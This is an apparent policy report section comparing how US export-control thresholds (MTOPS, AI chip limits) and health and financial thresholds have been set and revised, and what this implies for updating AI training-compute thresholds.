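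Officials had to raise the threshold. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 threshold, companies would have needed licences to sell many ordinary office computers to China.

The evidence for each new threshold was much weaker than the case for changing the old one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Stanford study behind the 1996 change. Testifying for the GAO, Johnson (1998) told senators in *Export Controls* that the study lacked empirical support for its claim that nobody could control sales of such computers. The researchers had also not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers, although the government had asked them to. Their lead author blamed poor government data. After the change, the number of licences approved each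 year fell from 395 to 42.

### The 180-day wait

Russia soon obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at the site where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. In November 1997 Congress responded with a law that partly reversed the 1996 change. According to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, the law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to the listed countries. Commerce and four other agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence.

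The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but the new level took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report. The report had to cover:

- how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one;
- all potential military uses of computers at the new level;
- the effect of those uses on national security.

The wait applied to the notification level, but the President could still change the licence level at once, so the two levels diverged. In August 2000 Clinton raised the licence level to 28,000 with immediate effect. According to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the notification level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. Until then, a company selling a 20,000-MTOPS machine to a civilian buyer in China needed no licence but still had to give notice and wait ten days. By the time the notification level reached 28,000,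 Clinton had raised the licence level to 85,000.

The administration had wanted a wait of 30 to 60 days. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, predicted that the "absurdity of this provision" would soon become obvious. He estimated that American companies exported only about two such computers a week, so the burden was small at first, but it grew as ordinary business machines passed the threshold. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), a computer industry group asked for 30 days. Congress settled on 60 that October, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*.

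The 1997 law also required officials to check on every exported machine above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery. Congress tied that figure to the notification level in 1999, so that one revision would change both. Elsewhere in the regulations, a special review procedure exempted computers up to 500 MTOPS. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security admits that it "repeatedly overlooked" this figure while raising the main one. AI laws could develop the same fault, since changing California's 10^26 threshold would not change the figures in New York and Illinois.

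### Reasons that did not satisfy the auditors

GAO reviewed the reports that presidents sent to Congress and found all of them inadequate. It could not properly assess the July 1999 levels, because the administration had justified them by calling certain computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. Officials had also relied on manufacturers' expected sales rather than actual sales.

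GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains how officials chose the August 2000 threshold of 28,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor machine with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS early the next year, and officials set the threshold slightly above that speed. The law required the President to address all potential military uses in his report. A government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the report mentioned only 22.

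The 2002 change began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. The President's report named ten manufacturers that would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, each server rated at about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a machine. Defense Department officials told the auditors that the level was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control, not by what the computers could do for a foreign army. Machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS could handle 98 per cent of the department's military computing.

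The Commerce Department disputed these findings and said its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded several shortcomings but argued that they did not matter, because buyers could link smaller computers together anyway. GAO had the stronger argument about procedure, since the law required three findings and the President's report dealt mainly with one. But GAO's criticism did not stop a new level from taking effect. The law gave Congress time to read the President's reasons but did not require anyone to accept them, so Congress could block a change only by passing another law.

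### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

The State Department was referring to clusters, groups of ordinary computers linked to work on one problem. GAO reported in 2000 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. A research centre in India also had a cluster. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

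However, clusters were easier to build than to run. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs by hand, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because of clusters, and in 2002 it objected to a higher limit because countries of concern would no longer have to struggle with clusters. These positions are compatible because the limit forced a foreign weapons laboratory to accept a worse substitute, which was useful, though much less than intended.

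MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and left out how fast data moved between the processor and memory. It also counted simple operations on short numbers, which cheap chips performed in bulk for video and sound. Counting these could overstate a machine's capacity for scientific computing by up to a factor of two.

The Stanford researchers had called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, but the government did not replace it until 2006. One obstacle was that the 1997 law named MTOPS, and the Commerce Department said in 2002 that replacing the measure would take a new statute. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions. President Bush introduced the new measure in February 2006 through an ordinary report to Congress under the same law, so the executive branch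 had apparently changed its mind about needing a statute.

The replacement counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that scientific simulations need. Officials then multiply the machine's top speed by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", where a teraflop is a trillion operations a second:

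- a vector machine reached it at 0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations a second;
- any other machine reached it at 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion.

A computer built from ordinary processors could therefore be three times as fast as a vector machine before it needed a licence. This suited the purpose of the controls, because vector machines were more valuable for weapons research and harder to buy elsewhere. The Defense and Energy departments had run benchmark tests to support the new formula. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to adopt it.

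The formula had better evidence behind it than the earlier levels did, but the threshold was just as hard to explain. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that auditors could not determine why officials chose 0.75 over the other values they had considered, because nobody had written down the steps. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers under strict conditions, and 28 of them would need no licence under the new threshold.

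### Chips made to fit the limit

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It therefore scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so officials probably set the limits to cover it.

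Nvidia needed to fail only one of the conditions to avoid the controls. It cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processing score unchanged and sold the resulting chip in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of Nvidia's next chip, the H100.

The bureau responded in October 2023, explaining that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. It dropped the connection speed criterion and kept the score of 4,800, now called total processing performance, as enough by itself to require a licence. It also added an alternative test, described by the legal news site Mondaq. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more.

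Performance density addresses the old problem of clusters. According to *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, it is meant to stop buyers from getting round the limit by using more, smaller chips. Suppose a chip scores 4,900 on 800 square millimetres, a density of about 6.1. If the manufacturer splits the design in two, each half scores 2,450 at the same density and still needs a licence. To get below 1,600, the manufacturer would have to split it into four chips scoring 1,225 each, and the buyer would then have four times as many chips to connect.

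The Bureau of Industry and Security also required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips just below the main limit. A chip with a score of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, for example, required notice. The notices let officials see the products that companies were most likely to design to avoid the rule.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also fell below this tier. It had a processing score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. That score was roughly 85 per cent lower than the H100's, a far larger reduction than Nvidia had made to meet the 2022 limits. But the H20 kept very fast memory, which the limits did not cover and which matters a great deal when a trained model answers its users. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Officials did both without redefining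 the performance limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took 13 months to replace its connection-speed limit and 11 years to replace MTOPS. It was faster because it can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public is still commenting on it. Companies complained about the haste. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given buyers in China time to stockpile equipment. The 180-day wait of 1997 did not carry that risk because it delayed a looser limit and left the stricter one in force.

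### The position in late 2026

By 2026 the main disputes were about who uses the chips and where. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on 31 May the bureau confirmed that any company with a parent in China needs a licence, wherever the company itself is located. Chinese firms may have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months before that, although Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the loophole had existed.

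A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in another country without importing any. On 16 November the Commerce Department began to address this with a new rule. *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that the rule requires licences for chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that it extends licence requirements to five more countries. Accounts of the timing conflict. Inquisitr reports that companies have 90 days, while *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the rule is in effect from 19 November.

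Meanwhile the government has been willing to license chips far above the limit. Nvidia's H200 scores more than three times the limit of 4,800, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster. One can therefore infer little about actual exports from a published limit without knowing how often officials grant exceptions. Under the older controls, the Commerce Department received 16 applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them.

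### An export limit of 10^26

An AI compute threshold appeared briefly in US export controls in January 2025, when the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish them, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 order had used the same figure only to require companies to report.

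The rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, on the grounds that restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download an equally powerful one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever a developer released a stronger open model above 10^26. This was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

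### Which lessons apply to AI thresholds

Export limits exist to keep a technology from rivals, and they block a sale unless officials permit it. Most AI compute thresholds only trigger duties, such as testing a model and reporting its failures. Officials' most common argument for raising the MTOPS limit was that foreign companies could supply the same computers. That is a reason to raise an export limit, since an American limit achieves little if a Japanese company will sell China the same computer. It is a poor reason to raise a safety threshold, because testing and reporting remain useful even when ten other companies have models just as good, each of which could cause harm.

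The danger of stockpiling also mostly disappears when a threshold applies to models instead of chips. A laboratory in China could buy chips before a limit took effect and use them for years afterwards, but a developer that hurries to finish a training run gains nothing if the new threshold also covers existing models.

Lag is also a problem for AI thresholds, and a worse one. The seven revisions to the MTOPS limit multiplied it by about 2.7 on average. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, so a threshold that followed them in steps of that size would need a revision about every seven months. The MTOPS limit only ever had to rise, so the export record contains no example of officials lowering a number to keep pace with better methods, as they would have to do with some compute thresholds.

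Companies will also design products to avoid a threshold, though they have less reason to do so when crossing it triggers obligations than when it restricts sales. Nvidia stood to lose its Chinese market, so it had good reason to redesign a chip within weeks. An AI developer just above 10^26 operations faces reports and audits, and may accept them in order to build a better model. Developers could still follow the example of the A800, in which Nvidia changed the feature it could most easily give up and kept the one its customers valued. A developer close to a compute threshold could do something similar by moving work from training to inference. The notification tier for chips just below the 2023 limit is a precedent for requiring reports from developers below the main threshold.

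Replacing the measure was harder than changing the number. Presidents could raise the MTOPS level every few months, but the measure stayed in use for a decade after experts lost confidence in it, partly because Congress had written it into law. The bureau could abandon its connection-speed limit after a year because it had written that limit itself. California's legislators have put training compute into a statute, so if it stops being a good guide to danger, it will remain in use until they agree on something better.

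## What exposure limits and financial thresholds show about updating

Computers outgrew the MTOPS limit so fast that officials had to keep raising it. Most regulated quantities change more slowly, and a threshold for workplace fumes or cash deposits can stay the same for fifty years. The six American rules below come from health and finance, and officials revise each in a different way. These are selected cases, and several are well known because their numbers went badly out of date, so they can't show how often updates succeed or fail. The rules also differ in much more than the method of revision, so comparing them can only suggest why an update succeeds or fails.

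| Rule | How the number arose | What prompts a review | Who decides | How long change took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace chemical limits | Officials copied about 425 existing limits in 1971 | No duty to review | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | 15 months for a mass update in 1989 | A court struck the update down in 1992 |
| Fine-particle air standard | Officials judged the health evidence, with scientific advice | A review every five years; earlier revision allowed | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | About three years, from 2021 to 2024 | A court upheld the new standard in 2026 |
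| Blood-lead reference value | The level that 2.5 per cent of young children exceed | New survey data | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Nine years, from 2012 to 2021 | More children qualify for follow-up |
| Cash-transaction report | The Treasury chose $10,000 in the early 1970s | Mainly political pressure | Treasury | No change in over 50 years | Inflation has made the rule far broader |
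| Bank-supervision line | Congress chose $50 billion in 2010 | Mainly political pressure | Congress, with some discretion for the Federal Reserve | Eight years, then a fivefold increase | A bank below the new line failed in 2023 |
| Merger filings | Congress chose $50 million in 2000 | The calendar | A formula | One year per revision | The threshold reached $133.9 million in 2026 |

### The chemical limits of 1971

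When Congress created OSHA, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards without public comment. OSHA used this authority in 1971 to set about 425 limits on chemicals in workplace air. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), about 400 of them came from rules for government contractors. Those rules drew on a 1968 list from a private association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). The limits mostly address acute effects and do not reflect newer research on chronic disease at lower exposures.

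OSHA calls many of its exposure limits "outdated and inadequate", and has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances since 1970. It has limits for about 470 substances, while the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, estimates that about 8,300 chemicals are in commerce in significant amounts.

In 1989 OSHA tried to bring its exposure limits up to date with a single rule. It argued that reviewing chemicals one at a time would take decades, so it compared its limits with ACGIH's latest list and considered 428 substances together. OSHA (1993) reports that it lowered 212 limits, added 164 for substances it had never regulated, left 51 unchanged and raised one. Its staff discussed more than 2,000 studies, surveyed 5,700 firms and projected that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) lists 58 significant standards that OSHA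 issued between 1981 and 2010. This rule was the fastest, at 15 months, and the average was seven years and nine months.

Employers and unions both sued. Industry groups complained that OSHA had bundled too many substances into one rule and allowed too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, argued that the method produced limits that were too weak. The two sides challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but in July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule.

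The judges relied on a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. OSHA had tried to cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1, and the Court held that OSHA first had to show a significant risk to workers at the existing limit. The justices gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of death as an example of such a risk, and OSHA has used that figure as a guide ever since.

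In *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (Justia), the judges accepted that OSHA's 1989 rule could cover many substances at once. But each limit needed its own supporting evidence, and OSHA had usually summarised a few studies and then declared the risk significant without estimating it. For bismuth telluride, it seemed to rely on a single study that found almost no effects in animals at several times the new limit. OSHA had also erred by setting the limit for vinyl bromide too high. By its own estimate, that limit would still lead to 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over their working lives, 40 times the usual guide. OSHA said a rule of this size left no time for detailed analysis.

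The judges had good reasons to criticise individual limits, but their ruling restored the 1971 limits, which OSHA had never had to support with this kind of evidence. It also removed about 400 new limits that nobody had challenged.

OSHA tried again in 1995 with a list of 60 substances, which it cut to 20 and then to seven. It researched these for several years but issued no rule. Exposure to some of the seven had fallen, and others would have taken too much staff time to analyse. At a meeting in 1996, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's approach. In 2011 the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, also endorsed updating the limits.

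OSHA has a faster procedure for emergencies but has stopped using it. An emergency standard takes effect at once, but OSHA must replace it with a permanent one within six months. Permanent standards usually take years, so the deadline makes the procedure nearly useless. Courts also suspended or struck down at least part of five of the nine emergency standards OSHA issued between 1971 and 1983.

OSHA now publishes its legal limits beside stricter ones from California, a federal research institute and ACGIH, and recommends that employers consider using the stricter limits. Many large companies have also set their own limits. Workers at firms that use stricter limits may therefore have better protection than the law requires, while workers at other firms depend on limits from 1968.

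### An air standard with a five-year review

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years and revise them where appropriate. One of these standards caps the annual average concentration of fine particles, or soot, in micrograms per cubic metre of air. These particles are no more than 2.5 micrometres across and can contribute to heart attacks and asthma.

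The EPA has often finished its reviews late. The first was due by the end of 1980, and the agency completed reviews of its particle standards in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart. Even so, it reconsidered these standards five times while OSHA left most of its chemical limits unchanged.

The 2020 review left the fine-particle standard at 12. After President Biden took office the next year, the EPA reconsidered it, added newer studies to its scientific assessment and lowered the standard to 9 in March 2024. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that all the members of the EPA's scientific advisory committee considered 12 inadequate. A majority favoured a figure between 8 and 10, and a minority one between 10 and 11. The EPA chose the middle of the majority's range, so an outsider can see roughly where 9 came from, which isn't possible for 10^26.

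The main legal issue was that this revision came outside the five-year cycle. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, reports that the EPA changed sides after President Trump returned to office. In November 2025 it asked the court to strike down its own standard, arguing that any revision needed the same "thorough review" as one made every five years. If the court had agreed, the administration could have dropped the standard without proposing a replacement and inviting public comment.

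The court refused on 26 June 2026. It held that the EPA must do the thorough review only in the five-year cycle, because requiring one every time would keep the agency "from responding promptly to changes in the relevant science". It also confirmed that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets or revises these standards, and found enough evidence to support a figure of 9.

The new limit has been slow to affect anyone. The EPA must first decide which areas meet it, and states with areas that don't must then plan how to reduce pollution. Jones (2026), in *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path*, reports that the agency missed its 7 February 2026 deadline for those decisions, and that in July a federal judge ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027, almost three years after the revision.

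On 28 August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026). They again faulted the EPA for not carrying out a thorough scientific review, Chemnick reports in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards* (2026).

The duty to review required the EPA to make a decision, but it did not determine the outcome. Two administrations reached opposite conclusions in under four years, although the second had some newer studies.

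### Blood lead and a moving percentile

From 1991 the CDC, the federal public-health agency, treated 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a child's blood as the level of concern. It replaced this with a "reference value" of 5 in 2012 and lowered that to 3.5 in 2021. The value is a trigger that helps doctors and officials decide which children and neighbourhoods need attention first.

The CDC sets its reference value for lead in children's blood at the 97.5th percentile, the level that only 2.5 per cent of children aged one to five exceed in a national survey. It uses a percentile because, as *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value* (2021) explains, researchers know of no safe level of lead, so the CDC could not base the value on the point where harm begins. The United States has roughly 20 million children of that age, so about 500,000 are above the value when the CDC calculates it. As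 lead exposure falls, so does the 97.5th percentile, and the CDC can lower the value without first settling how much harm a given amount of lead does.

Officials also set the first compute thresholds by looking at the models that existed at the time. Unlike those officials, the CDC stated its formula and has used it again.

However, if contaminated water pushed the 97.5th percentile of children's lead levels from 3.5 to 6, the formula, applied mechanically, would raise the reference value to 6. A child at 5 would then no longer qualify for attention, although the lead would be just as harmful as before. A percentile is a reasonable way to decide whom to help first when staff are limited, but it doesn't measure safety. A relative threshold for AI would have the same defect.

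The value does not update automatically either. In 2012 the CDC's advisers recommended that it recalculate the figure every four years, but it took nine. The committee recommended 3.5 on 14 May 2021 (CDC, 2021), and the agency announced the change on 28 October. According to the CDC, the current value is based on survey data from 2015 to 2018, so in late 2026 the newest of those measurements are about eight years old.

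### Ten thousand dollars in cash

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report large cash deposits and withdrawals to the government, which uses the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion. The law let the Treasury set the amount, and the Treasury chose "more than $10,000" in the early 1970s and has never changed it.

Consumer prices have risen about eightfold since then, so $10,000 now buys what about $1,250 did at the start. In a comment letter to regulators, Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that $10,000 would once have bought two Corvettes. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in the 1970s partly because it applied to "abnormally large" transactions, but it can now apply to ordinary ones such as the sale of a used car. Banks and other businesses now file around 20 million of these reports a year.

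Anthony also argues, correctly, that nobody has published data showing that $10,000 is the right amount for catching criminals. But adjusting the threshold for inflation would only restore the value chosen in the 1970s, which was also unexplained. Comparing how often investigators use reports of different sizes would provide better evidence, though a $12,000 report that is useless by itself might still help an investigator connect several accounts.

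Pressure to raise the threshold grew in 2026. In a letter of 9 June, Representative Warren Davidson and other lawmakers asked for higher thresholds and put the financial sector's annual cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion (Orrick, 2026). That total covers everything banks do under the act, including monitoring customers for suspicious activity, so it does not show how much a higher cash threshold would save. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that Andrea Gacki, who heads the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, told lawmakers in July that senior officials might act. The bureau had not included a higher threshold in its related rule proposal. In 2020, Congress had told the Treasury to study the thresholds, but this did not lead to a new number.

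The Treasury has revised temporary thresholds much more quickly. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* describes an order that requires certain money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses near the southwest border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. An earlier order set the threshold just above $200. According to PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* (2026), a renewal ran from 7 March to 2 September 2026. Because such an order expires, officials have to decide every few months whether to keep, change or drop the threshold, whereas the permanent threshold stays in force unless they act.

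Customers could easily avoid the report by splitting a $15,000 deposit into two. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split deposits in order to avoid reporting. AI laws have no equivalent rule for a developer that stops a training run just below a threshold. Such a rule would be hard to write, because a developer can nearly always give an ordinary commercial reason for a smaller run.

### The bank-supervision line

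After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised that threshold to $250 billion, while allowing the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. The American economy had grown by about 37 per cent between the two laws, so indexing the threshold to economic growth would have raised it to just under $70 billion. The rest of the increase reflected Congress's judgement that medium-sized banks posed less danger than it had thought in 2010.

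Silicon Valley Bank lobbied for the change. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, told a Senate committee that the bank's business was low-risk and that the $50 billion threshold was too low. By the end of 2022 the bank had about $209 billion in assets. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. It failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

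Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review that named four causes. The bank's managers had failed to control its risks. Supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming, and they had been too slow to make it fix the problems they found. Fourth, the way the Federal Reserve applied the 2018 law had hampered supervision by "reducing standards, increasing complexity, and promoting a less assertive supervisory approach".

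This finding is narrower than the claim that raising the threshold caused the bank to fail. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's concession that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made it more resilient. Congress had also allowed the Federal Reserve to be stricter with a bank of this size, so part of the loosening was the regulator's own choice.

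The Federal Reserve's inspector general investigated separately. Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), a law firm's reading of the inspector general's report, finds it more critical of the supervisory staff. By that reading, the inspector general blamed the looser rules for weaker supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Davis Polk advises large banks, which have an interest in that conclusion. Still, in both accounts, supervisors made serious mistakes that a lower threshold alone would not have corrected.

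The bank also grew unusually fast, roughly tripling in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. The Federal Reserve measured size as an average over four quarters and then gave banks time to adjust, so the stricter rules took effect well after the bank had passed the size threshold for them. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 has a similar lag, and AI companies can grow faster than banks.

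### Merger filings, revised every January

Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal government before completing it so that officials can check whether it would harm competition. In 2000 Congress set the main threshold at $50 million and required annual adjustments in line with gross national product, the total income of the country's residents and businesses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds and Fees Announced* (2026). The threshold rose from $126.4 million in 2025 to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, about a month after the Federal Trade Commission announced the change.

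The same formula moves the related thresholds. The table in Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026) shows that a $10 million threshold had risen to $26.8 million, growing by the same factor of 2.68 as the main one. Officials are therefore unlikely to raise the main number and forget a connected one, as export officials did with their 500-MTOPS exemption. The formula can also lower the thresholds. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that they tend to rise every year except in recessions, and the main one fell from $94 million to $92 million after the pandemic downturn.

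Indexing merger thresholds to the size of the American economy works well because their purpose has stayed the same and nobody seriously disputes that figure. It preserves Congress's original judgement about which mergers are large enough to check, but it can't show whether that judgement was right.

### Deadlines and the right to sue

GAO's figures provide some systematic evidence that deadlines speed up revision. Congress or the courts had set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months. GAO's overall average implies that the other 49 took about 100 months on average. The comparison probably overstates the effect of a deadline, because Congress excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine. Congress and the courts may also have set timetables mainly where the need for a standard was obvious.

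The air-quality cases suggest that a deadline can have an effect even when an agency misses it. When the EPA was late in deciding which areas met the soot standard, states and health groups could sue, and a judge gave the agency a new date. GAO points out that OSHA has no duty to review its standards periodically, so a union that considers the 1971 limits too weak cannot sue over a missed review date.

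A review duty also makes it harder to keep an old number without a reason. When the EPA retained the standard of 12 in 2020, it had to publish an explanation, and several groups challenged the decision. OSHA does not have to explain each year why a limit from 1971 is still adequate.

Neither of the main AI laws sets an enforceable deadline for deciding whether to change its threshold. California's yearly review produces only advice, and the European Commission has a duty to amend its threshold but no deadline for doing so.

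The deadline for reviewing an AI threshold would also have to be much shorter than the EPA's five years. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 243 in five years. If officials finished a five-year review three years late, as the EPA did in 2020, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 6,600.

### Choosing an index

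The level of the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold would depend heavily on the index used to update it. If the Treasury had tied it to consumer prices in the early 1970s, the threshold would now be about $80,000. If the Treasury had tied it to the size of the economy, as merger thresholds are, it would be about $250,000. Before choosing a formula, a legislature has to decide whether the rule is meant to catch transactions of constant purchasing power, which would suit a consumer price index, or transactions that are large relative to the whole economy, which would suit an index based on the economy's size.

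A legislature could index the dollar figures in SB 53 with a one-sentence provision, but no published statistic would be suitable for indexing the compute thresholds. Setting those thresholds at a percentile, as is done for blood lead, would at least avoid having to estimate the efficiency of training methods, but officials would first need to survey developers' compute totals.

An index also can't adjust a threshold for new evidence. The case for lowering the soot standard rested on health studies, which no economic or population series could have replaced.

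### Who has to prove what

OSHA and the EPA both tried to tighten limits to protect health, but under very different legal requirements. OSHA had to show that each chemical posed a significant risk at its existing limit, and that each affected industry had the technology and money to comply. The EPA had to explain why its new standard was needed to protect public health, and could not weigh the cost. Judges also examine OSHA's evidence more strictly.

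The legal tests probably explain part of the difference in outcome, but OSHA was also defending 428 numbers at once, while the EPA was defending only one. An agency that revises several AI thresholds together should therefore give separate reasons for each, so that a court can strike down one and leave the rest in force.

Under most of these rules, anyone who wants to change a number must justify the change, but nobody has to defend the existing one. This favours the first number, even if officials chose it hastily. OSHA copied its limits, and the Treasury offered no data for $10,000. In AI, Biden's order gave no reason for 10^26, but opponents of California's AB 1 can reasonably demand evidence for 10^25. Temporary thresholds like those on the border reverse the burden, since officials must act to keep them. A legislature could do the same by giving a compute threshold an expiry date, but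 it would risk having no threshold if it failed to agree on the next one.

### Lobbying in both directions

These cases give limited support to the idea that lobbying always loosens a threshold. The bank threshold fits best, because a bank that later failed had argued for the change. Businesses also fought the soot standard, but states and health groups have so far defended it successfully. In the workplace case, unions challenged the new limits as too weak and industry challenged them as too strict. Their challenges left both with the 1971 limits, which OSHA considered worse for workers than its own proposal. Banks and their allies have good reason to want a higher cash threshold and now have support in both parties, but the threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026.

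Delay favours whoever prefers the current number, such as employers when a chemical limit stays high or investigators when a cash threshold stays low. In the dispute over compute thresholds, 10^26 will remain in California law unless the legislature agrees on a replacement, even if David Sacks does not win his argument with Anthropic.
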